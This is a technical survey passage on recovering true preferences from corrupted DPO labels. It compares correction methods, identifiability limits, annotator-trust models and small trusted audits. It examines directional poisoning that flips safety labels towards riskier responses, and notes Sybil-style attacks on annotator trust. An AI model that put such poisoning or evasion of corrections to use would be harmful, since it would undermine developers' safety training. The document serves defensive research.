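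The proof lets flips depend on the content of the pairs in any way, so it seems to cover directional corruption, provided that the initial DPO fit already points in the right direction. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a minority of content-dependent flips can violate this assumption. If the flipped labels consistently follow some other preference, DPO drifts towards that preference and RW-DPO stays near it. They also state that none of their experimental settings meets the conditions of the main theorems, although a further result covers some of these settings.

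### FA-DPO: predicting flips from the pair

FA-DPO, from Xu and colleagues, has the same likelihood as RW-DPO but doesn't give each pair a free weight. It predicts the flip probability from a list of features $h$ with a logistic regression:

$$\varepsilon_i = \sigma(\omega\cdot h_i + \omega_0).$$

The features are the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, their log-probabilities under the model, and their DPO scores.

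FA-DPO trains the regression and the policy in alternation. After a warm-up, it updates $\omega$ for a number of batches with the policy fixed, then updates the policy using the new flip probabilities, and repeats. If the policy often contradicts the labels on pairs with a large length gap, raising $\varepsilon$ for those pairs makes the observed labels more probable. Pooling pairs this way has an advantage over judging each label alone, because a pattern across hundreds of pairs is much stronger evidence than one disagreement.

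Of the methods in this section, FA-DPO comes closest to modelling directional corruption, because it treats label flips as dependent on content. However, its features stay the same when the two responses are swapped, so it cannot learn that the errors favour the unsafe response.

That is less of a handicap than it sounds, because a high enough flip probability would still repair the corrupted safety group. With 20% of labels favouring the safer response, $\varepsilon = 0.875$ gives back the clean rate of 0.9:

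$$0.125 \times 0.9 + 0.875 \times 0.1 = 0.2.$$

FA-DPO would have to learn this value, but the training loss doesn't favour it once the policy has fitted the corrupted labels, because predicting 0.2 with $\varepsilon = 0$ explains those labels equally well. Xu and colleagues prove that the flip model converges to the right answer, but only for the case where the policy already predicts the clean preferences correctly. The features would also need to distinguish safety pairs from others, and length and log-probability may not.

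### What each method needs, and which flips it faced

PLC-DPO, RW-DPO and FA-DPO correct wrong labels without using trusted labels or an external reward model, so they count as provenance-free. The table shows where the experiments still used outside information and what kinds of label flips the methods were tested on.

| Method | Evidence used for correction | Outside information in the experiments | Flips tested |
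|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | Margin relative to recent margins | A reward model, for evaluation only | Random flips, "hard-pair" flips, added ties |
| RW-DPO | Margin relative to the spread of margins | Clean validation labels to tune the simulations | Random flips on a language model; content-dependent flips in simulation |
| FA-DPO | Length, log-probability and DPO scores | None for correction | Simulated content-dependent flips on language models |

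None of the three methods was tested on labels flipped to favour unsafe responses, and none of the tests measured safety. The denoising in *SAFER*, described earlier, targeted safety, but it removed pairs instead of correcting their labels.

### Results with random flips

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs, with three runs per setting. A reward model compared each model's answers with those of a model trained with plain DPO on clean labels, so 50% means equal quality. The last column shows the share of clean test pairs that each model ranked correctly after training with 30% of the labels flipped.

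| Loss | Win rate, 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | Accuracy at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 65.3 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 66.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 64.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 61.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 61.2 |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO maintain their win rates at every flip rate, while DPO's falls by more than 15 points. This is strong evidence that per-pair methods can protect the quality of a model's answers against random flips. However, the win rates were steady only after two epochs. After one epoch, both methods were already ahead of the other three, but raising the flip rate from 10% to 30% lowered RW-DPO's win rate from 46.2% to 31.6% and PLC-DPO's from 44.8% to 32.6%.

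In the accuracy column, the two methods with the highest win rates ranked clean test pairs worst, although a model trained on better labels should rank them better. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped. Some of their advantage therefore probably comes from a change in how the model writes rather than from corrected labels.

Cho and colleagues report larger gains for PLC-DPO in their own tests. With 30% of labels flipped at random, the same small model trained with PLC-DPO beat one trained with DPO on clean labels in 61.9% of comparisons, compared with 26.9% when trained with rDPO. RE-PO, which also uses an estimated probability to weigh each label against its reverse, reached 38.8%, so correcting individual pairs doesn't guarantee success. The test used only 80 prompts, and results on clean data varied by about 7 points between runs.

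A comparison on another dataset, Nectar, isolates the effect of noise better because PLC-DPO had no advantage over DPO on clean labels (a 50.0% win rate). When both methods were trained on the same corrupted labels, PLC-DPO's win rate rose to 56.5% with 20% of labels flipped and 72.3% with 30% flipped.

*Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of 13 ways to clean preference data, likewise judges each method by how well a model performs after training on the cleaned data. Most developers care about that performance, but it doesn't establish that a method changed the right labels.

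### Do the corrections land on the flipped labels?

Cho and colleagues measured this directly by recording which labels they had flipped. With 20% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO's flip weight had an AUROC of 0.731. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label gets a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so random guessing would give 0.5. The average flip weight was 0.473 on flipped labels and 0.197 on unflipped labels.

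That is a real signal but a weak basis for reversing labels. There were four times as many unflipped labels as flipped ones, so about 62% of the total flip weight fell on the unflipped labels. Some of these, but not most, were probably wrong in the original dataset.

Cho and colleagues got much worse results in another test, which used what they call "hard-pair" corruption, a term they don't define. The AUROC was 0.29 with 5% of labels flipped, 0.49 with 20% and 0.59 with 30%. At 5%, the average flip weight was 0.07 on the flipped labels and 0.28 on the rest, so the method rated the wrong labels as less likely to be flipped than the right ones. It also gave "flipped" as the most likely verdict for 26% of all pairs, five times the actual share. If "hard" means that the two responses are close in quality, the result is less surprising, because the limit on single labels leaves little to detect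 in such pairs.

Luo and colleagues also measured PLC-DPO in their own experiment and found that its correction didn't target flipped labels. At flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, flipped labels received 10%, 20% and 30% of the correction, the same as if it had chosen pairs at random. This doesn't directly contradict the 0.731, because they were promoting a rival method and recomputed the weights from the final model instead of recording them during training. But it suggests that good win rates need not come from finding the flipped labels.

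RW-DPO's own corrections were more accurate but still far from precise. It reduced the weight of about 30% of the flipped labels and 11 to 13% of the clean ones. Flipped labels made up 26%, 43% and 51% of the labels it down-weighted at the three flip rates. By the earlier arithmetic, these shares are too low for reversing the suspected labels to help.

In simulations with a simple linear model, the same method found 95% of the flipped labels when flips affected only clear-cut pairs, and 91% of the labels it flagged had been flipped. The gap suggests that the method is limited mainly by the language model's margins, which are poor evidence of whether an individual label is wrong.

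### Results with content-dependent flips

Luo and colleagues also simulated flips concentrated on pairs with a high value of some feature unrelated to quality. When the features had a skewed distribution, these flips changed the direction of the preference that DPO learned, as directional corruption does. With correct labels, the fitted direction was about 9 degrees from the true one. At 10% flips, the error was 16 degrees for DPO and 14 for RW-DPO. At 40%, it was between 58 and 59 degrees for both. RW-DPO's small advantage at 10% had disappeared at 40%, even though the researchers had tuned the method on clean labels.

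FA-DPO produced much stronger results. Xu and colleagues generated the flips with a random logistic model of the same features that FA-DPO uses. They then gave FA-DPO only the length features, so it could not match the true pattern exactly. The table shows the percentage of clean test pairs each model ranked correctly with 40% of the training labels flipped.

| Model and data | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
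|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0 | 65.7 | 64.0 | 78.9 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 78.5 |

These are the best results against structured flips for any method in this section. The researchers flipped a label whenever the logistic model gave it a flip probability of at least 0.8, so nearly all pairs with certain features had reversed labels and the local majority was wrong. FA-DPO still recovered the right preferences on the test set.

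It could do so because the policy had learned what a good response looks like from the other 60% of the pairs. Length, for example, doesn't change which qualities make an answer good, so the policy could use what it had learned to detect that the labels on the affected pairs were reversed.

Directional corruption of safety labels is harder to correct because the corrupted pairs may be the only ones that show the safety preference. Labels on capitals and spiders don't teach a model to warn people about toxic gas. If there are many correctly labelled safety pairs on other topics, they could serve the same role as the clean 60% in the earlier calculation with pairs that share parameters. FA-DPO would then also need a feature that identifies the corrupted topics.

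### When the model has learned the wrong preference

A method that uses the model's predictions to judge labels can reinforce the model's mistakes, which researchers call self-confirmation. The safety group from the worked example has 800 labels for the riskier response and 200 for the safer one. Suppose plain DPO runs until the gradients from the two sets of labels cancel, so that the model scores the riskier response 1.39 higher than the safer one, and a correction method is then applied.

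Under PLC-DPO, the average margin over all 10,000 labels is 1.67 and the standard deviation is 1.33. The 200 honest safety labels have a margin of −1.39, which gives $z=-2.3$. With equal constants, their flip weight is 99.8%, and 85% of the loss on those pairs uses the reversed label, which favours the riskier response. The 800 labels for the riskier response have a margin of +1.39. Because the mean is subtracted, their $z$ is −0.2, so PLC-DPO gives them low confidence too, but 79% of their loss still uses the given label. If all these weights stayed fixed, the safety margin would settle at −1.41, close to the −1.39 reached by DPO, and only the tie loss would keep it from falling further.

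RW-DPO leaves the 800 wrong labels at full weight because they match the model's preferences. Once the 200 correct labels cross the threshold, their weight drops towards the floor of 0.54. The 800 then have more influence than the 200 at every possible margin, and the preference for the riskier response keeps growing until training stops. FA-DPO changes nothing, because the policy already accounts for the labels. Hölder-DPO flags the same 200 correct labels as wrong, as the earlier section on outliers showed.

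Starting from a safety-trained model helps less than one might expect, because DPO margins start at zero however strongly the reference policy favours safe responses. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO therefore can't detect the earlier safety training from these margins, and both begin with plain DPO on the corrupted labels.

A developer could make the safety training visible by using a reference policy from before it. Suppose the margin still favours the safer response by 1.39 when the correction begins. The same PLC-DPO calculation then gives the 800 flipped labels a $z$ of −1.9 and puts 84% of their loss on the reversed label. The margin would settle at +1.76. The same 1,000 labels therefore lead to opposite preferences depending on the starting margin.

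The model's initial preference for the safer response may not last until the correction starts, because plain DPO weakens it first. If the safer response starts with a margin of 3, the net pull towards the riskier response is about 750, compared with 300 at a margin of zero, because flipped labels pull hardest when the model favours the other response. A short warm-up would make the correction more likely to work. PerpCorrect avoids this problem because its perplexity measure needs no reference policy, and a safety-trained model might well assign higher perplexity to a dangerous answer than to a warning. In either case, the evidence against the corrupted labels comes from the data used for the earlier safety training.

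### PLC-DPO's controls for self-confirmation

Cho and colleagues recognise the danger and tested for it, using only random flips or clean data. At a 20% flip rate, extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training hardly changed the AUROC (0.734 compared with 0.731) and raised the average win rate over three benchmarks from 71.0% to 73.6%. They also found that the first fifth of training contributed only 1.9% of the total correction, so unreliable early margins had little direct influence.

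These controls address mistakes that a model makes because it has been trained on too little data. When labels are flipped at random, more training fixes such mistakes, since most labels are right. But more training on the corrupted safety group makes the model more confident in the wrong answer, so the longer warm-up that Cho and colleagues suggest when the data distribution shifts would make the problem worse here. They also acknowledge that the margin can be misleading when the policy and the reference share systematic errors.

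The third check compared PLC-DPO with an independent reward model on 8,000 held-out pairs with no added flips. The reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the dataset's labels, and PLC-DPO's flip weight predicted those disagreements with an AUROC of 0.779. This check is the most useful of the three against directional corruption. If a reward model trained on other data agreed with the 200 correct safety labels, the comparison would expose the problem. But this check relies on knowledge from outside the dataset.

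## What labels alone cannot reveal, and what knowledge of their origin adds

Suppose the 1,000 safety pairs in the worked example all resemble one in which a user asks how much ibuprofen they can take in a day. One response gives a figure, and the other tells the user to ask a pharmacist. The dataset has 800 labels for the figure, the riskier response, and 200 for the pharmacist. Those labels could have arisen in two different ways.

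### Two worlds with the same labels

In world A, honest annotators find the referral unhelpful and favour the figure 80% of the time, and nobody interferes with their labels. In world B, honest annotators favour the referral 90% of the time, but each label that favours it then flips with probability 7/9. The share of labels for the safer response is

$$q_A = 0.2, \qquad q_B = 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{9} = 0.2.$$

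The prompts and responses are the same in both worlds, and each label favours the safer response with probability 0.2, so every possible dataset is as likely in world A as in world B. Any method that uses only the dataset to decide which response honest annotators prefer therefore answers "the riskier one" with the same probability $r$ in both worlds. It is wrong with probability $1-r$ in world A and $r$ in world B. These add up to one, so in at least one of the worlds the method is wrong at least half the time and does no better than a coin toss.

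Neither more pairs nor more labels per pair would help. A million pairs would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.2. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) cites an earlier result that working out the noise takes at least three "informative" labels per example, but each of three labels on an ibuprofen pair would still favour the safer response with probability 0.2 in both worlds.

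Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove a limit for ordinary classification when label flips can depend on both the example and its true label. The worst-case excess error of any method that sees only noisy labels stays above a constant proportional to the average noise rate. They also show that ordinary training already achieves the best possible bound of this kind, so a more sophisticated method can do better only if some further assumption holds.

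*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel. It studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. A biased user perceives a good result as good with probability $u$ and a bad result as good with probability $v$, so an option that succeeds with probability $\mu$ seems to succeed with probability $u\mu + v(1-\mu)$. An unbiased user whose options actually succeed at that rate makes the same choices with the same probabilities, so someone who sees only the choices can't tell the two users apart. World B has the same form, with $\mu = 0.9$, $u = 2/9$ and $v = 0$.

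Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can sometimes tell the two users apart by making an option fail several times in a row and watching whether the user abandons it. This intervention exposes a user who discounts results that contradict their expectations, but it provides no information about a fixed bias with $v = 0$, the case that matches world B.

For bleach and ammonia, the safer response should surely win in both worlds, whatever annotators think. But a developer who decides this is applying their own safety rule, and they don't need labels for the pairs it covers. The ibuprofen pair is harder because refusing to give a figure that is printed on the packet may be needless caution.

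### Assumptions that break the tie

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions under which recorded labels reveal what people prefer. One of them, consistency, requires the recorded label to be the one the person would give for that pair of responses. World B violates this condition, but the dataset doesn't show it. A developer therefore needs a further assumption to tell the worlds apart, and four assumptions can do this.

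- *A reliable majority.* If honest labels outnumber flipped ones on every kind of pair, the observed majority is right and the labels come from world A.
- *A limit on the number of flips*, such as the budget that Trim-K needs. Turning a 500–500 split into 200–800 takes 300 flips, so anyone certain that there were fewer can rule out world B. For a group of 100 pairs, the limit would have to be below 50 flips, or 0.5% of the dataset, even if the observed labels were unanimous.
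- *A trustworthy starting model*, which the correction methods in the previous section need. In world A, an overcautious starting model would count 800 honest labels as errors.
- *Preferences that carry over from other pairs.* If annotators reward caution about chemicals and electrical wiring, and the same standard applies to medicines, the ibuprofen labels look wrong.

Assuming that most labels are correct, or that only a limited number were flipped, can only confirm what most labels already favour. To overturn a corrupted majority, a developer needs a starting model or a set of other pairs that they have reason to trust more than the labels in question.

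For preferences to carry over, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require that a few underlying features of the text determine the preference, and that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the data. They also argue that the topic usually changes how much a feature matters. For instance, a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing. The importance of caution may also depend on the topic, so a referral could be the better answer to a question about a gas leak but a worse one to a question about ibuprofen.

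### What annotator identity adds

If we know which annotator gave each label, we can distinguish worlds that look the same from the labels alone. Suppose nine annotators each labelled 1,000 helpfulness pairs and about 111 safety pairs. In world A, each annotator favours the safer response on about 22 of the 111 safety pairs. In one version of world B, two honest annotators favour it on 100 pairs each, while the other seven always choose the riskier response. In both worlds, about 200 labels favour the safer response and 800 favour the riskier one, but in world B the annotators fall into two clearly different groups.

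Without the labellers' names, the labels from all nine look like the work of a single labeller whose errors depend on content. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) formally describes noise that depends only on the example as the special case of labeller-dependent noise with one labeller.

However, knowing who gave each label doesn't show which group is honest. Two unusually cautious annotators and seven honest ones who dislike referrals would leave the same record. If someone flipped the labels in the finished file instead, all nine annotators would show the same 20%, and knowing who they were wouldn't help.

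### TriTrust: a trust score that can be negative

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, designed TriTrust to use the labels of annotators who are consistently wrong. It learns one reward function $R$ for everyone and a trust score $\alpha_k$ for each annotator $k$, whom they call an expert:

$$P(k \text{ prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R(y_1) - R(y_2))\big).$$

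When two responses differ in reward by 2.20, an expert with trust 1 prefers the better one 90% of the time. An expert with trust 0 chooses at random, and one with trust −1 prefers the better response only 10% of the time. Training raises an expert's trust when their labels agree with the current reward and lowers it when they disagree. Once an expert's trust is negative, each of their labels counts as evidence for the response they rejected.

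The formula contains only the product of trust and reward difference. Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust score leaves each product unchanged, so the labels can't distinguish a correct reward from its exact opposite. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, under two conditions on which items the experts compare, nothing else of importance remains undetermined:

1. Suppose two sets of rewards and trust scores predict the same probability for every comparison. Since $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, the products must match: $\alpha_k\,\Delta R = \alpha'_k\,\Delta R'$.
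2. For each expert, the new reward differences are therefore the old ones multiplied by a constant, $\alpha_k/\alpha'_k$.
3. If two experts label the same pair, and its rewards differ, their constants must be equal. A chain of such overlaps linking all the experts forces one constant $a$ on everyone.
4. If the comparisons also link all the items, then $R' = aR + b$ everywhere. TriTrust rescales the trust scores so that the largest has absolute value 1, which leaves only $a = 1$ or $a = -1$. The constant $b$ has no effect on any preference.

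TriTrust starts with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every expert, so its first update is an ordinary fit in which the larger side determines the sign. Starting from large random rewards removes this advantage. The table gives the share of 200 simulated runs that ended with the correct sign.

| Experts | Rewards start at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
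| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

Hosseini and colleagues tested every mixture of reliable, random and adversarial experts in a group of ten. When reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones, TriTrust found the correct sign in about 99% of runs. When the two were equal in number, its success was close to chance, and when there were more adversarial experts, it learned the reversed reward. Random experts had little effect because their labels don't favour either direction.

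The remaining experiments used four continuous-control tasks, in which simulated robots learned to run, walk, open a door or sweep an object into place. In the sweeping task, with one adversary among four experts, TriTrust reached about 85% success. The best of the three comparison methods reached about half that rate, and the other two stayed near zero. No two experts labelled the same pair in these experiments, so the proof doesn't cover them. None of the tasks involved a language model or unsafe text.

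TriTrust gives each expert a single trust score for all topics, which would cause a problem if it were applied to safety labels. In the nine-annotator example, the seven dishonest annotators label helpfulness correctly. If the reward were right, their labels would agree with it about 81% of the time, compared with 90% for the honest pair, and their trust scores would settle at about 0.66. TriTrust would therefore give their safety labels somewhat less weight but would not invert them. In the simulations, it likewise reduced the weight of an expert who reversed labels only some of the time but did not invert that expert's labels.

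With seven such annotators against two, the reward for safety pairs would probably be wrong. If it favours the riskier response, the seven agree with it 91% of the time and the honest two only 82%, so the honest annotators are trusted less. This is the self-confirmation described earlier, except that it affects trust in annotators instead of labels.

A separate trust score for each topic would allow inversion, but most annotators would then have to be reliable within each topic. Even a majority may not be enough. Five honest annotators and four who always choose the riskier response would split the 1,000 safety labels 500 to 500, because the honest annotators sometimes disagree with one another, while the other four always agree.

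### RE-PO: estimating annotators and labels together

RE-PO applies a similar idea to language models. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each annotator a reliability $\eta_k$, the probability that a label from annotator $k$ matches the true preference. The method alternates between estimating which labels are correct and updating everything else:

1. For each label with margin $m$, compute the probability that it is correct, given the model and the annotator:

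$$w = \frac{\eta_k\,\sigma(m)}{\eta_k\,\sigma(m) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-m)}.$$

2. Train the model on the given label with weight $w$ and on the reversed label with weight $1-w$.
3. Move each annotator's reliability towards the average $w$ of their labels.

Suppose the model contradicts a label by a margin of 3. The label has a 31% chance of being correct if the annotator's reliability is 0.9, but only a 7% chance if it is 0.6. A method given only the pair and the margin has to treat both cases alike.

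Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO's reliability estimates converge to the true values if the model already predicts the true preference probabilities. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to treat wrong labels as reliable. RE-PO also has the same sign problem as TriTrust, and starting every annotator's reliability at 0.9 favours the solution in which most labels are right.

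The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the trained model's answers with reference answers. The UltraFeedback-based data had no annotator identities, so RE-PO treated all the labels as if they came from one person. MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, includes identities for 227 annotators.

| Data | Model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
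| UltraFeedback-based | Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 35.5 |
| UltraFeedback-based | Llama-3-8B | 40.8 | 44.1 |
| MultiPref | Mistral-7B | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| MultiPref | Llama-3-8B | 36.7 | 41.1 |

RE-PO improved on DPO in all four cases, and on the UltraFeedback-based data it also beat rDPO, which scored 28.1 and 37.3. But these results are weak evidence that knowing who gave each label helps. The largest gain came without any annotator identities, and the MultiPref comparison is with plain DPO, not with RE-PO run without those identities. The 7-point gain on Mistral-7B also depended on the starting reliability, since values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave win rates of only about 31.

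In a controlled test, Cao and colleagues gave two simulated annotators copies of the same dataset and added increasing noise to one copy. RE-PO's reliability estimates closely matched the true values for both annotators. This result is better evidence that the method can identify a careless annotator. Cao and colleagues did not test annotators whose errors favour unsafe responses.

### Correcting a bias without trusted labels

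Sometimes a developer suspects a particular bias, such as a preference for long answers, and tries to estimate and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, examine this for language models that compare answers. Each answer $i$ has a quality $\theta_i$ and a feature $x_i$, such as whether it is elaborate, and the judge prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

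$$\sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b)\big),$$

where $c$ is the bias. Adding $\delta x_i$ to every quality and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves all these probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine only the sum $\theta_i + c\,x_i$, and a judge who unfairly rewards elaborate answers looks the same as one who compares better answers that happen to be elaborate.

In 48 sets of real verdicts, Xu, Zeng and colleagues varied $c$ and refitted the qualities each time. The best fit was equally good for every value of $c$, to four decimal places, even with 26 times as many comparisons of the same design. But they could estimate a bias towards the first-listed answer, because a developer can show the same two answers in either order.

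Correction methods still produce an estimate by assuming that quality is unrelated to the suspected feature. When the researchers built answers that satisfied this assumption, correction helped five inexpensive judges identify the five best answers, and the share they found rose by 0.20 to 0.32. On real summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tended to be better, and correcting for length lowered that share from 0.52 to 0.43. In simulations, correction became harmful once the correlation between feature and quality exceeded about 0.45, although this threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 across configurations.

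For safety labels, the suspect feature would be whether a response warns or refuses, which is closely tied to the response's quality. If the method attributed the entire observed preference for riskier responses to bias, the safety margin would move from −1.39 to about zero. That would be a mistake in world A and an improvement in world B, though still well short of world B's true margin of 2.20.

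Xu, Zeng and colleagues found one design that identifies the bias without trusted labels. They wrote a plain and an elaborate version of each answer with the same content, so that a judge's preference between the two reflects bias rather than quality. This works for length and formatting. An equivalent for safety is hard to see, because removing the warning from an answer about bleach changes the answer's quality.

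### A gate that uses trusted labels

The alternative is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the original ranking does. Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested this gate on 60 sets of answers, drawing the trusted labels 100 times for each. With five trusted labels, the gate allowed a harmful correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions, and with ten or more it allowed none. Because 60 sets are too few to show that the risk is zero, they put its upper limit at 6%.

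The gate was less reliable at switching correction on when it would help, doing so in 34% of cases with 10 trusted labels and 59% with 40. With 40 labels, the share of the best answers found was 0.76, compared with 0.85 if correction had always been on where it helped. Those 40 labels cost about 14 cents from a stronger judge, ten times as much as the inexpensive judge's own evaluation, and human labels would cost more.

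### An audit of 40 pairs

A developer can also use trusted labels to determine which of the two worlds produced the safety labels in the 10,000-pair dataset. Suppose the developer can get 40 trusted labels from someone who judges as an honest annotator would.

If the developer draws the 40 pairs at random, only about 4 of them will be safety pairs. Two honest annotators agree on 82% of pairs, so the trusted labels would match a clean dataset on about 33 of the 40 pairs and the corrupted one on about 31. Chance alone moves these counts by two or three, so the audit would probably miss the corruption.

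If the developer draws all 40 from the safety pairs, the picture changes:

| Labels on 40 safety pairs | For the safer response | For the riskier response |
|---|---|---|
| In the dataset | 8 | 32 |
| Trusted, if world B is true | 36 | 4 |
| Trusted, if world A is true | 8 | 32 |

A developer who followed the majority of the 40 trusted labels would choose the wrong world less than once in 10,000 audits. The same labels also provide an estimate of the honest rate, and so of the size of the correction. Restoring the honest rate recovers the clean margin. Reversing every safety label would be cruder, because it would repair the 700 flips but also reverse 300 honest labels, leaving a margin of 1.39.

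The auditor has to recognise which pairs involve safety but doesn't need to know who labelled them. The auditor also has to choose the right category to sample. If the corruption affects only the 100 pairs about medicine doses, a sample of 40 safety pairs again contains about 4 of them.

### When provenance and trusted labels mislead

Comparing annotators reveals a bias only if some of them don't share it. If all nine annotators prefer confident medical answers, as in the antibiotics example, their records look alike and every method above gives them similar trust. Consistency isn't a reliable sign of accuracy either, because an annotator with a firm bias would easily pass a consistency test. It still matters whose labels a developer keeps. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's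 verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

A reliable annotator can also have an unusual labelling record. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. A method that compares annotators without accounting for their questions could mistake this expertise for unreliability.

Annotator identities are only useful if each one belongs to a different person. TriTrust's starting rule favours the larger side, and in its experiments every expert labels equally many pairs. An attacker who labelled with enough accounts could therefore become the majority. RE-PO starts every annotator at the same reliability, so an attacker could abandon a distrusted account and open a new one. Neither study tested such attacks. On an open site such as Chatbot Arena, most accounts cast too few votes for anyone to judge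 their reliability.

Even a genuine annotator whose name is known can exaggerate their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues that an annotator can steer the trained policy by changing how often they choose each response.

Finally, trusted labels come from people or models that make mistakes. In the choice-blindness experiments described earlier, people rarely noticed when someone had swapped their answer, so asking annotators to confirm their own labels is a weak check. Language models are not an easy substitute. Wu found that they caught nearly all swaps when their earlier reasoning was visible, but missed more than half when it was removed.

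Random mistakes would do little damage to the audit. If 10% of the trusted labels were flipped at random, about 33 of the 40 would still favour the safer response in world B. A shared bias would do more damage. If confident answers misled the auditor into reversing four ninths of the labels that should favour the safer response, the expected split would be 20 to 20.
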